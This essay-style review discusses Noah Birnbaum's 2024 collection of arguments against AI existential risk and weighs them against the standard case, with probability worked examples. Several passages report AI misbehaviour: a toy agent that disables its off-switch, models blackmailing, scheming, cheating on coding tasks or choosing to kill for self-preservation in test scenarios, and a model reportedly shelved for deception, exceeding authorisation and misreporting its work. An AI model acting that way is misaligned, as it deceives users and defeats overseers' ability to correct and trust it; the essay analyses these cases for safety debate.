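# Noah Birnbaum's "Against AI As An Existential Risk" (2024) and the arguments it collects

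## What the essay is and what it argues against

*Against AI as an Extinction Threat* is a 2024 essay by Noah Birnbaum, then an undergraduate at the University of Chicago, that collects arguments against the view that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. It is about 5,000 words long and appeared on Substack, a newsletter platform. On 30 July 2024 Birnbaum announced it under the title *Against AI As An Existential Risk* on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites where many readers believe AI could destroy humanity. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. LessWrong is the home of the "rationalists", a community interested in clear reasoning and, since its early days, in the dangers of AI.

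The two titles differ slightly in meaning. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so the term also covers futures in which people survive but machines irreversibly hold all the power. An argument that AI will not kill everyone does not rule out those futures. Most of what Birnbaum collected applies to both, and he used the terms more or less interchangeably.

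Birnbaum belonged to the community he was addressing. He studied philosophy and economics, and in an early EA Forum profile he described himself as co-president of his university's effective altruism group and founder of its Rationality Group. Shortly before posting the essay, he met people at a rationalist meetup who were very confident about AI risk but had never heard many of the counterarguments. He also thought the worried side had organised its case far better than the sceptics had. In the essay's opening lines, quoted in Reletter's newsletter directory entry for his Substack, *Irrational Community*, he grants that many people argue "pretty reasonably" for the risk but complains of "very little work done to organize the arguments" against it.

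That complaint was roughly fair. People worried about AI risk had long organized their replies. Luke Muehlhauser, for instance, maintained an index of rebuttals to named critics, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, tagged by issue. One recurring tag is "malevolence confusion", the mistake of thinking the worry is about machines turning evil. But lists of sceptical arguments did exist. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace had already set out the standard argument in numbered steps and gone through the holes she saw in it. Grace works at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the risk, so the most organized criticism available at the time came from someone inside the field.

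### The standard case

Anyone who wants to argue against AI risk has to decide which version to argue against. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, written on behalf of their AI company Mechanize, protest that "there is no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that unites the people who worry. They have a point about the texts. Still, the published versions overlap a good deal, and most of them fit into five steps:

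1. People build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly any intellectual task a person can.
2. The AGI pursues goals.
3. Those goals are misaligned: they differ from what its developers or users intend.
4. It gains enough power to act on them.
5. Humans cannot correct it, and the loss is permanent.

Grace's outline starts after step 1, with the words "if superhuman AI systems are built". Her conclusion is conditional, so doubts about when or by what technical route AGI will arrive don't undermine the rest of her outline.

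Grace lists three reasons for step 2. The first is that goal-directed behaviour is useful, so companies will pay for it. The second is that training may produce it even where nobody intends it. The third is a set of "coherence arguments", which run roughly as follows. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It will pay a little to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B, which leaves it with B again and less money. An agent that stops losing money this way ends up choosing as though it were maximising a single quantity. So a system with a few loosely held aims might, over time, come to pursue a fixed aim consistently. Grace reports this as a reason people give, and says only that the arguments "may" imply it.

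Step 3 concerns alignment, the property of an AI system whose goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Developers train modern systems by rewarding good behaviour rather than programming their goals directly, so a system can learn a different goal that produces the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives the step as the claim that humans "won't figure out" how to make systems whose goals are compatible with human welfare. It also lists selected counterarguments to each argument, and the first for this one is that it is unclear whether AI will tend to have bad goals.

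Step 4 rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources, power and self-preservation. A system whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to sell shoes would both benefit from more computers, and neither could pursue its goal after being switched off. *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* adds that disempowering humanity would be useful for a large range of misaligned goals, so a misaligned AI that was able to do it would try. Another of the paper's premises is that if an AI is capable of disempowering humanity and tries to by 2100, it will succeed by 2100.

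Step 5 depends on that premise, because even a severe failure is an existential catastrophe only if people can't repair it. Defenders of the case say that step 4 makes repair unlikely, since a system has a reason to resist any change that would stop it reaching its goal. People in these communities sum up their view of the whole chain as their "p(doom)", the probability they give to an existential catastrophe caused by AI.

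### What Birnbaum collected

Eight of the essay's arguments come up in Birnbaum's announcement or the discussion under it (the announcement's list ends with "and more!"). They differ in what they would establish if they were sound.

Only one of the eight flatly denies a step. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, rejects step 4 because he holds that the drive to dominate is a social phenomenon and does not come with intelligence.

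Five other arguments give reasons to be less confident in the case for doom without disputing any particular step. The case is conjunctive, meaning that its conclusion needs several premises to be true together, and Birnbaum's heading for this point was that long-winded arguments tend to fail. Forecasters can find no good reference class, or set of past cases from which to estimate how likely this one is. The uncertainty may be Knightian, meaning that nobody can give it a well-founded probability. Many AI experts disagree with the worried side, as do many superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions. Finally, the idea strikes many people as weird, which Birnbaum offered as a small consideration with many qualifications.

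The remaining two arguments concern what to do. One, from international game theory, is that if AI stays aligned, a country does best by building it faster than its rivals. The other is that the problem is intractable, so effort spent on it would achieve little. Neither gives a reason to think the risk is small. When an EA Forum commenter, harfe, pointed this out about the game theory argument, Birnbaum agreed and called it "more a point for acceleration".

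The collection argues less directly against AI as an existential risk than its title suggests. The five confidence arguments give reasons to be less sure of the standard case, but they don't show which step in it is false. Someone could accept the intractability argument and still have a p(doom) of 90%. Direct support for the claim that AI is not an extinction threat comes from LeCun and from whatever specific doubts Birnbaum raised while going through the long list of premises.

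### The dispute over one-sided lists

The EA Forum post drew five comments and little attention. The discussion on LessWrong was longer, and much of it was about whether anyone should write this kind of essay.

One commenter objected to collecting every argument on one side of a controversy because he thought it leads an author to include weak ones. He thought it would be better to collect the best models of the question and weigh them against each other. Another complained that Birnbaum equivocated about whether he endorsed the arguments. Birnbaum had called them "the best arguments" and invited readers to tell him why he was wrong, yet the essay began by disclaiming any opinion and reported LeCun's arguments without saying whether LeCun was right. A third thought that the main work was checking how the arguments stood up to replies, and that most of them did not stand up well.

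Birnbaum answered that his own opinion was unimportant. He said that he invited correction at the end of every post and had recently published a piece against utilitarianism despite being more or less a utilitarian. He added that the best arguments for a position can still be pretty bad. He declined to attach credences (degrees of belief, expressed as probabilities) because readers could set their own and nobody should care about the numbers of a random undergraduate. He had left out the counterarguments to keep the piece from becoming a forty-minute read.

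Birnbaum gave another reason for including LeCun's argument. He thought it misunderstood parts of the debate, but that LeCun was probably smarter than he was, and that an argument belongs on the list if several very capable people find it convincing. This is a respectable way to treat disagreement, but on this reasoning the evidence is LeCun's belief in the argument, which the essay already counts under expert disagreement. A reader who lowers their p(doom) once for LeCun's argument and again for the dissent of experts like him has used the same evidence twice.

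By contrast, *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, an AI researcher's response to the AI Impacts list, opens by saying that the risk is real but far enough off that work on both capabilities and safety should simply continue. Even readers who disagree can therefore tell what each of the ten points is meant to support.

Birnbaum's later writing leaves little doubt that he takes the risk seriously. Commenters who read the 2024 title as a statement of his own belief misread him, though the mistake was understandable. In undated comments on LessWrong, he describes arguing for shorter AI timelines against a more cautious friend, and criticises Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for acknowledging the graver risks only in a "hand-wavy way". He still defends giving weight to superforecasters, while accepting that their poor record on AI benchmarks counts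 against them. He also helps to run the Generator Residency, a programme that brings generalists into AI safety work. In February 2026 he published a post on preparing for "warning shots", public displays of misalignment that fall short of catastrophe. He argued that the old assumption that no such warning would come looks weaker than it once did. He was disputing one part of the classic case while accepting much of the rest.

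### Whether a rebutted argument should still count

Birnbaum's most substantive defence of the format was that even an argument with a solid rebuttal should shift a reader's estimate a little, because nobody is 100% sure of a rebuttal. He thought people are too quick to ignore an argument once they have found a satisfying answer to it. His main critic in the thread agreed that this was technically true but thought it was beside the point.

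It is easy enough to check with invented numbers. Suppose a reader's p(doom) is 20%. She meets a new argument against the risk which, if sound, would bring her down to 5%. She also knows a rebuttal and is 95% sure that it works, in which case the argument has no force and she stays at 20%. Her new estimate should be

0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 5% = 19.25%.

So Birnbaum is right that she should move, but only slightly. If she is 99% sure of the rebuttal, her estimate falls to 19.85%. The problem arises when she meets many such arguments. Ten of them, each with the same 5% chance of cutting her estimate to a quarter, would together take her from 20% to under 14% if their chances of success were independent. They seldom are, because arguments on one side of a question tend to share assumptions and fail together. Someone else could also compile ten equally weak arguments for doom and push her estimate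 back up.

A worse problem is that the calculation ignores how the arguments were collected. Birnbaum searched for the best ones he could find, and the outcome of a search is itself evidence. Suppose a diligent search for reasons to think AI is safe has a 50% chance of finding at least one strong argument if AI is safe, but only a 20% chance if AI will cause a catastrophe, since strong-looking arguments for false conclusions are rarer. The probability of finding only weak arguments is then 80% if catastrophe is coming and 50% if it is not, so that result favours catastrophe by 8 to 5. The reader's odds of catastrophe go from 1:4 to 1.6:4, and her p(doom) rises from 20% to about 29%.

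If the search had found strong arguments, her estimate would have dropped to about 9%. The average of her two possible estimates, weighted by how likely each outcome was, has to equal the 20% she started with. Anyone who would lower their estimate after finding good arguments must therefore raise it after finding none.

How much the weakness of these arguments counts against Birnbaum's position depends on how thoroughly he searched for better ones. He described the essay as an attempt at "all of the best arguments", and a reader who accepts that description and finds the arguments poor should become more worried. But he was a student writing under a length limit, so it is more reasonable to treat the essay as a modest search. If such a search were 90% likely to produce weak arguments given catastrophe and 80% likely otherwise, a 20% estimate of catastrophe would rise only to 22%. Either way,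 the claim that a rebutted argument still counts in favour of its conclusion holds for a single argument the reader had not foreseen, but not for a list presented as the best available.

### Premises instead of lists

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) complain, much like Birnbaum, that scepticism about AI risk has had little rigorous treatment in academic work. They examine fewer arguments than Birnbaum does, but in more depth. They chose three that are common in public debate, rewrote them as explicit premises and conclusions, and tested the premises. The Distraction Argument holds that talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harms AI does now. The Argument from Human Frailty holds that the danger comes from human failings, not from the machines. The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument holds that people would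 have many opportunities to step in before a catastrophe.

The Distraction Argument shows the benefit of this method. Written out, it assumes that attention to one problem reduces attention to the other, and that present harms deserve the attention more. The first premise is an empirical claim about newspapers, funders and legislators that someone could check. Judging the second requires some view of how large the existential risk is, so the argument cannot also serve as evidence that the risk is small. In a list like Birnbaum's, it would have appeared beside LeCun's as another argument against doom.

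The Checkpoints argument addresses step 5 of the standard case. Birnbaum's readers would have recognised its structure, in which each checkpoint is one more thing that has to go wrong before the catastrophe happens. How much the checkpoints lower the probability of catastrophe depends on whether they would fail independently or all at once.

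## The argument that a long chain of premises is improbable

The checkpoints argument is a special case of Birnbaum's point that long-winded arguments tend to fail. He listed at least sixteen propositions on which the case for doom might rest, beginning with the claim that developers will somehow have enough training data. He put an asterisk beside those that would help the case but aren't necessary to it.

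The arithmetic comes from the chain rule of probability. For three premises A, B and C, it is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B),

and each further premise adds a factor for its probability given all the earlier ones. Suppose sixteen premises each have a probability of 0.9 and are independent, so that the truth of one gives no information about the rest. The product is 0.9^16, or about 0.19. Someone could find every premise very likely and still have good reason to doubt the whole set.

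But the 0.19 figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If only ten of the sixteen premises are necessary, the product rises to about 0.35. If four of those ten have a probability of 0.9 and the other six have a probability of 0.98 once the earlier ones hold, it rises to about 0.58, so the conclusion can be more likely than not even with the same list of sixteen doubts.

### Objections on LessWrong

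One LessWrong commenter objected that anyone can split any prediction into as many pieces as they like. A forecast of rain tomorrow can be split into forecasts of rain on each house in a street. If a hundred houses each had an independent 0.9 chance of rain, the chance of rain on all of them would be below one in 37,000. But the chances are not independent, because rain on ninety-nine of the houses makes rain on the hundredth almost certain. A forecast of a dry day can be split just as easily, and so can a forecast of a good future with AI. The commenter suggested that a good future requires developers to understand how to give the system its inputs and be confident that it has no bugs, and requires people to solve various problems of politics, coordination and moral philosophy.

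The two lists can't both be right. If catastrophe needs sixteen independent things, each with probability 0.9, and a good outcome needs sixteen others, then each outcome has a probability of about 0.19, and more than 60% of the probability belongs to neither. At least one list must contain items that are correlated or unnecessary. A reader might suspect the list for a good outcome, because people survive a great deal of buggy software, whereas a catastrophe requires that nobody stops it. Someone who thinks a single flaw in a superhuman system would be fatal will disagree, and counting premises can't settle that disagreement about AI.

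Birnbaum granted that even simple arguments can be split into many pieces. He still held that an argument with more premises, and less likely ones, deserves less credence, and he asked for the version of the doom argument with the fewest premises. He was right that such an argument deserves less credence, but all of the reduction comes from multiplying the probabilities. Once someone has done that properly, the number of premises is no reason to lower the credence further.

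The commenter also worried that authors carelessly include unnecessary premises, each of which wrongly lowers the conclusion's estimated probability. A good example from Birnbaum's list is the proposition that the current neural architecture paradigm can scale up to AGI, especially without great breakthroughs. Another commenter pointed out that AGI might be developed in a different way. LeCun and François Chollet, an AI researcher, both doubt that language models will lead to AGI, yet both think AGI is fairly likely within twenty years. The second commenter added that the proposition, if true, might even make the risk lower, if language models are safer than whatever would replace them.

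Birnbaum replied that he had starred this proposition as unnecessary and asked his critic to read the section more carefully. That answers only half the objection, because the star still marks the proposition as helpful to the case for doom, and it may not be. Suppose there is a 60% chance that current methods scale to AGI, with a 10% risk of catastrophe if they do. If they don't, suppose there is an 80% chance that another method succeeds, with a 20% risk of catastrophe if it does. The risk is then 10% if current methods scale and 16% if they don't, or 12.4% overall. An author who treated the proposition as necessary would count only the 6% from current methods and miss more than half the risk.

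The data and scaling premises have become much easier to accept as models have kept improving up to late 2026. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that models can carry out many long, complicated tasks without human oversight. Some researchers are still betting that AGI needs something more, but if they succeed, they will have found another route to AGI.

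The remaining objection concerns the later premises. Whether developers will find enough data is hard to estimate, but the question is clear. Item sixteen has to be estimated for a world where the previous fifteen propositions are all true, and few people have useful intuitions about such a world. Birnbaum agreed, said he had briefly noted the problem of independence, and recommended "big error bars and less certainty". A worked-out estimate makes it easier to judge whether wide error bars help his side.

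### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written while he was at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave a probability to each of six premises, each conditional on those before it. They concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. The systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. By 2070:

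1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
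6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises multiply to about 5%. He said he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit the premises, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His estimate was still in double digits when he announced his move to an AI company in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

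Carlsmith had anticipated most of what the LessWrong commenters would say to Birnbaum. He warned that people may fail to imagine the earlier premises being true, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. People may also hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so that adding premises lowers the final probability whatever the subject. And because catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false, he called his figure a lower bound. As a partial check, he restated the argument with three premises and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of premises made no difference, because he had tried to keep his probabilities consistent across versions and was used to thinking in six premises.

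Some readers thought the result too low. In the discussion of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one commenter objected that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070. The forecaster Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, blamed the framing. Carlsmith had asked what it would take to avoid catastrophe, and Lifland thought he should have asked what it would take to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Under Lifland's framing, safety is the outcome that requires many steps. Carlsmith defended his method on the grounds that a direct guess at the conclusion can hide how many things have to happen. That seems logically right, though it doesn't show that his six steps are the best ones.

 

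Carlsmith's sensitivity tests also answer the question about error bars. His total ranged from about 1% with low-end figures for the premises to about 40% with high-end figures. Weighting those two extremes equally gives about 20%, four times his central estimate of 5%. Even a 10% weight on the high figure, with the rest on the central estimate, gives 8.5%. A small probability has far more room to rise than to fall, so following Birnbaum's advice will usually raise the estimate.

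Carlsmith's numbers also show how much a low estimate can depend on doubts about progress. A reader who now regards his first two premises as settled, and changes nothing else, gets 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 10%. In explaining his 40% for premise 3, Carlsmith noted that fifty years is a long time to make progress on controlling what AI systems aim at. That figure may also need to change, since systems that arrive decades early would leave much less time for this work.

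### A 2.6% estimate and a reply

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog used a similar method in his 2025 critique of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods. Bentham's Bulldog named five things that could prevent this and gave each a probability on the assumption that the others had failed:

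| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training produces well-behaved systems | 70% | 30% |
| More sophisticated alignment methods work | 70% | 30% |
| Near misses lead people to shut the AI down | 60% | 40% |
| The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 80% |

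Multiplying the last column gives 2.6%. He separately estimated a risk of perhaps 8% that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, such as through human misuse.

In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the same institute as Yudkowsky and Soares, accuses Bentham's Bulldog of the "multiple stage fallacy". This is Yudkowsky's name for getting a low probability by splitting an event into many stages. People commit it when they don't update enough on the earlier stages having happened, overlook other routes to the same outcome, or give every stage a middling probability.

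Bentham's Bulldog knew of the fallacy and said he had avoided it by explicitly conditioning each stage on the failure of the others. He contrasted his case with the statistician Nate Silver's stage-by-stage argument against Donald Trump's chances of winning the 2016 Republican nomination. A candidate who has passed three of Silver's stages will probably pass the rest, whereas an AI that is misaligned after ordinary training might still be aligned by better methods.

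Harms thinks that last step is the weak point. Bentham's Bulldog expects better methods to work partly because of several techniques that ordinary training already includes, such as rewarding good behaviour and training in many environments. The third row of the table matters only if those techniques have already failed. Harms suggests merging the two rows into a single 91% chance of alignment, which leaves the total unchanged but makes the optimism easier to see.

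He also shows that the method can produce high estimates of risk as easily as low ones. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and someone with no particular knowledge of any year gives each a 99% chance of survival. These figures imply a 63% chance of catastrophe over the century.

Harms's attack on the shutdown stage is less convincing. He says a shutdown requires an AI to be frightening and people to notice, band together, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is only about one in three, well below the 60% in the table. But here Harms makes the mistake he has just described, because the steps are plainly correlated. A world that has united against an AI and beaten it is much more likely to ban the technology.

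But if Bentham's Bulldog accepted this figure and also cut the chance that better methods work from 70% to 40%, to remove the double counting, his total would rise to about 9%. That is more than three times his original estimate and close to the philosopher Toby Ord's 10%, which Harms thinks he should be nearer to, but still far from certainty. If he also gave ordinary training no chance of working, as he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares do, the total would rise to about 29%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether current training produces systems with acceptable goals, which depends more on evidence about AI systems than on how anyone divides up the argument.

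Harms also points out that some of the safety in the table comes from people banning superintelligence, either before anyone builds it or after a near miss. Yudkowsky and Soares want such a ban. A reader whose p(doom) is low because she expects a ban agrees with them that the technology is dangerous.

Neither estimator found his own number reassuring. Carlsmith called the risk "disturbingly substantive" when his figure was 5%. Bentham's Bulldog compared his 2.6% to riding in a car with a ten-year-old at the wheel. Moderate doubts about five or six premises can lower an estimate from 90% to a few per cent, but lowering it much further takes stronger doubts. To get below one in a thousand with six equally likely premises, each would need a probability of less than about 32%.

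### Chains of imprecise concepts

Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, expresses a more careful version of Birnbaum's worry. He is uneasy about estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070, but he doesn't claim to know how conjunctive the case is. When a breakdown like Carlsmith's gives a low number, he thinks the method may be biased, or the catastrophe may really require several separate things to happen. He would give some probability to each explanation, but felt pressure in his social circle to accept the first without considering the second.

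His deeper concern is that the concepts in the premises may be too vague to support a long inference. Many of the early arguments he absorbed were about an idealised mathematical agent or a much more powerful version of Eurisko, an early AI program that could modify its own rules. He is unsure which of those fears apply to systems built by deep learning. He also distrusts the inference from "an arbitrarily capable system would be dangerous" to the claim that systems built in the next few decades will be dangerous. The first claim can be true while the nearer-term systems show the same problems only in a limited form, and multiplying the premises' probabilities would not reveal that "capable" had changed meaning between the two claims.

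Sempere uses the land value tax as a comparison. In theory, the tax distorts no economic decisions, because nobody can produce more land and a site's value doesn't depend on what its owner does. The reasoning looks sound and has persuaded many people. But someone has to measure the value of the land separately from everything built on it, and doing so may introduce inefficiency.

Sempere proposes estimating the probability that a model's concepts are robust enough to support its chain of inference, and the risk if they are not. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance of doom, its concepts have a 50% chance of being good enough, and the risk is otherwise 10%. The overall estimate falls to 45%. The same correction raises an estimate of 2.6% to 6.3%. Distrust of long arguments moves both figures towards whatever a person would believe without the argument, so it supports scepticism about doom only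 if that starting point is low. Sempere's own estimate, after taking his doubts into account, was around 10%.

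## Whether AI would seek power, and whether countries should race

LeCun disputes step 4 of the standard case, in which a misaligned AI gains power. He set out his argument in 2019 with the neuroscientist Tony Zador, in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They hold that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in human evolution, when clever primates gained rank and left more offspring. In other animals the two come apart. Orangutans are intelligent but mostly solitary, and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. As premises, the argument runs:

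1. A system will try to dominate humans only if it has a drive to dominate or to survive.
2. Animals have such drives because natural selection favoured them, and intelligence alone does not produce them.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection, and nobody has to build these drives into them.
4. So AI systems will not try to dominate humans.

None of this depends on doubts about AI progress. In a later post reported in The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, LeCun wrote that AI will undoubtedly surpass humans in every domain. He still expects people to stay in charge because they will design AI to resemble a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member".

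Birnbaum himself thought LeCun misunderstood parts of the debate. People who worry about AI deny the first premise, but few of them would deny the second, which is plausible.

### The reply from instrumental convergence

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, replied in a public exchange with LeCun and Zador, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions to collect as much reward as it can. The agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off first, and the agent has a button that switches off the human.

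Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is p. An agent that leaves the button alone gets 1 − p on average, and one that presses it gets 1. Pressing is better whenever p is above zero, even though the model includes no survival instinct or desire for power. The same reasoning applies to any goal that an agent is more likely to reach if it keeps running, or if it has more money or computers.

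Zador objected that attacking humans is dangerous, because they may retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. The toy model can include this risk. If the attack fails with probability f, and failure means no coffee, pressing the button is worth 1 − f, so the agent should press only when f is smaller than p. A weak robot should therefore leave people alone, but f falls as systems become more capable, so Zador's objection is weaker for the systems people worry about. He also suggested that an all-powerful robot could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch and leave the humans alive. That robot would still have taken a good deal of power, since nobody could switch it off, and Russell answered that this outcome should also be avoided.

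In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, the alignment researcher TurnTrout complains that nobody in the exchange saw that they should have been arguing about how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, or that training produces power-seeking. That seems right. Russell's model proves that an agent can have a reason to seek power without any instinct for it, which is enough to refute the first premise, but it doesn't show how often real systems will have such a reason or act on it.

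LeCun had several replies. He argued that the robot no longer has a reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee. This works for a single errand, but less well for a system that has to run a business indefinitely. He also argued that people could fight a rogue machine by attacking it physically or by building a second AI to neutralise it. He thought the second AI would win because specialised machines beat general ones given equal computing power, but someone would still have to align that second AI.

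LeCun put most weight on safeguards. He wrote that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without terms to protect people and some way of adding more. He compared the worry to saying that cars without brakes would kill people, but cars need brakes because they would be dangerous without them. His argument now depends on developers getting the objective right or correcting it in time, which is step 3 of the standard case, rather than on machines lacking a drive to dominate.

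LeCun said that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had since stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell replied that the company had therefore given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. Both had a point, because competent people made the mistake and were able to fix it, partly because the system had no means of resisting. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, thought the dispute came down to whether people can handle misaligned values. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and Russell would not.

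### Grace's doubts about goals and values

Grace offers better reasons for doubt, because the coffee example doesn't refute them. She accepts that an agent which always maximises some quantity would often have reason to control everything it could, but doubts whether companies will build agents like that. She describes "weak pseudo-agents", systems that make an outcome more likely without looking for new ways to bring it about. For example, a robot might tidy a house by following a huge set of rules such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It would reliably tidy the house, but it wouldn't search for other ways to keep it tidy, such as disabling its owner.

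The coherence arguments are supposed to show that systems will move away from this harmless condition. Grace points out that a system can try to become more coherent and fail. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It tries to fix this by valuing oranges and pears equally. Its other preferences now imply that apples are better than pears, but it still prefers pears to apples, so it is as incoherent as before. She suspects such failures are less common than successes. Still, the pressure towards coherence is finite, and nobody has shown that it is strong enough to matter within a given time.

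She also doubts that most goals would make a takeover worthwhile. A person who wants to win a timed chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess. Grace would like some good romance, and world domination would help a little if it took no effort, but it would take an enormous amount. An AI might find it easier. The case for doom holds only if it is so much easier that it becomes the best plan for a wide range of goals, which is the same question about f and p as in the coffee robot example.

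Grace points out that people's values already differ. If an AI's values were no further from a typical person's than a stranger's are, a future under the AI's control might be no worse than one under the stranger's. Older writing on AI risk held that human value is "fragile", since leaving out one component, such as a dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace compares this to a child drawing a face from memory and leaving out the nose. Image generators trained on many faces almost never make that mistake, and AI that learns values from examples may likewise end up close to human values.

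Grace acknowledges that training might produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended values until it is free to act on others. The comparison with faces would not help in that case, because those other values could be almost anything.

Grace also argues that humans dominate other animals largely because they share and accumulate discoveries, so we should not expect an AI slightly smarter than one person to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann among them. This is a good argument against a single brilliant AI taking over, but a much weaker one against many AI systems working together. She guesses that AI would be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating.

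In 2022 she concluded that the risk was a reasonable concern, but she could not see why anyone would think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely. She also suggested that, if her doubts about goals were right, demand might be mostly for systems that turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything in the world. That forecast looked worse by 2026, when companies were selling agents that carry out long tasks on a computer. These agents may still be pseudo-agents in her sense, since pursuing a task is not the same as maximising something above all else, but fewer of them are weak.

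### What frontier models have done

Yudkowsky and Soares cite several incidents as evidence that AI systems acquire goals nobody intended. These include blackmail and scheming by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, regular cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's hypothetical scenario in which several models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves. Barnett and colleagues reply that every incident shows recognisably human behaviour, so the evidence favours "human drives" over the alien ones Yudkowsky and Soares predict. They add that such behaviour is rare.

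This reply does not support LeCun's third premise, that AI has no survival instinct because it never evolved. Language models learn from text written by humans, who did evolve, and may pick up human drives from it. If Barnett and his co-authors are right that models are human-like, AI can acquire a wish to survive or dominate without natural selection. If they are wrong, the models in Anthropic's scenario may have reasoned their way to self-preservation, as Russell predicted. Either explanation undermines the argument from evolution, though models' behaviour in an invented scenario is weak evidence of how often they would do the same in real use. Human-like drives also don't guarantee safety. An EA Forum commenter pointed out that a selfish human who became superintelligent would be dangerous too.

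Barnett and his co-authors object more generally that the theory is unfalsifiable. Millions of people use AI every day, in situations unlike its training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a model trained to sound friendly will sound friendly whatever its goals are. The critics reply that a colleague who brings cookies to the office may likewise be generous or may be planning to poison everyone, but the second theory is implausible without specific evidence.

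In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point response, S.K. observes that no known model could survive without humans or take over, so a plot would gain it nothing. Seeing no plot is then more reassuring the more likely people would be to notice one. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% probability that a model has dangerous goals, and a model without them has a 1% chance of appearing to plot. Seeing no plot lowers her estimate to about 2.5% if a dangerous model would have a 90% chance of being caught plotting, but only to about 18.5% if that chance is 10%.

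Good behaviour is weak evidence about a system that has no opportunity to gain from behaving badly. But if good behaviour barely counts against the theory that AI would seek power, the theory's supporters need some other observation that would, and Barnett and his co-authors are right to ask for one. One candidate is the trend in misbehaviour as developers gain experience. Barnett and his co-authors expect misbehaviour to shrink, because they think developers mostly get what they train for. They argue that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company deployed them, noticed problems and fixed them. They also think that training shapes a model's motives more precisely than evolution shaped human ones, since training adjusts every connection in the network and evolution could only adjust the genome.

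The trend has been uneven. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that it fell short in staying within its authorisation and in reporting its work to users. IANS also reports, as a separate development, OpenAI's disclosure that some of its agents had accessed US and Australian government websites in ways the company had not intended.

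LeCun expected that only foolish designers would leave out safeguards, but OpenAI, one of the world's most experienced developers, trained a model that exceeded its instructions and misreported its work. This also counts against the view that developers get what they train for, unless that view allows for developers sometimes rewarding behavior by mistake. Grace's exception for deceptive systems now seems less theoretical, although a model that misreports its work may not be hiding a long-term plan. These reports don't show any model trying to gain lasting power.

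The episode also gives the optimists some support. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, and the company gave up a planned product because of them. Sceptics expect checkpoints like this to work, and this one did. It would be less reassuring if a later model passed the same tests because it had become better at recognising them.

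### How much time there would be for corrections

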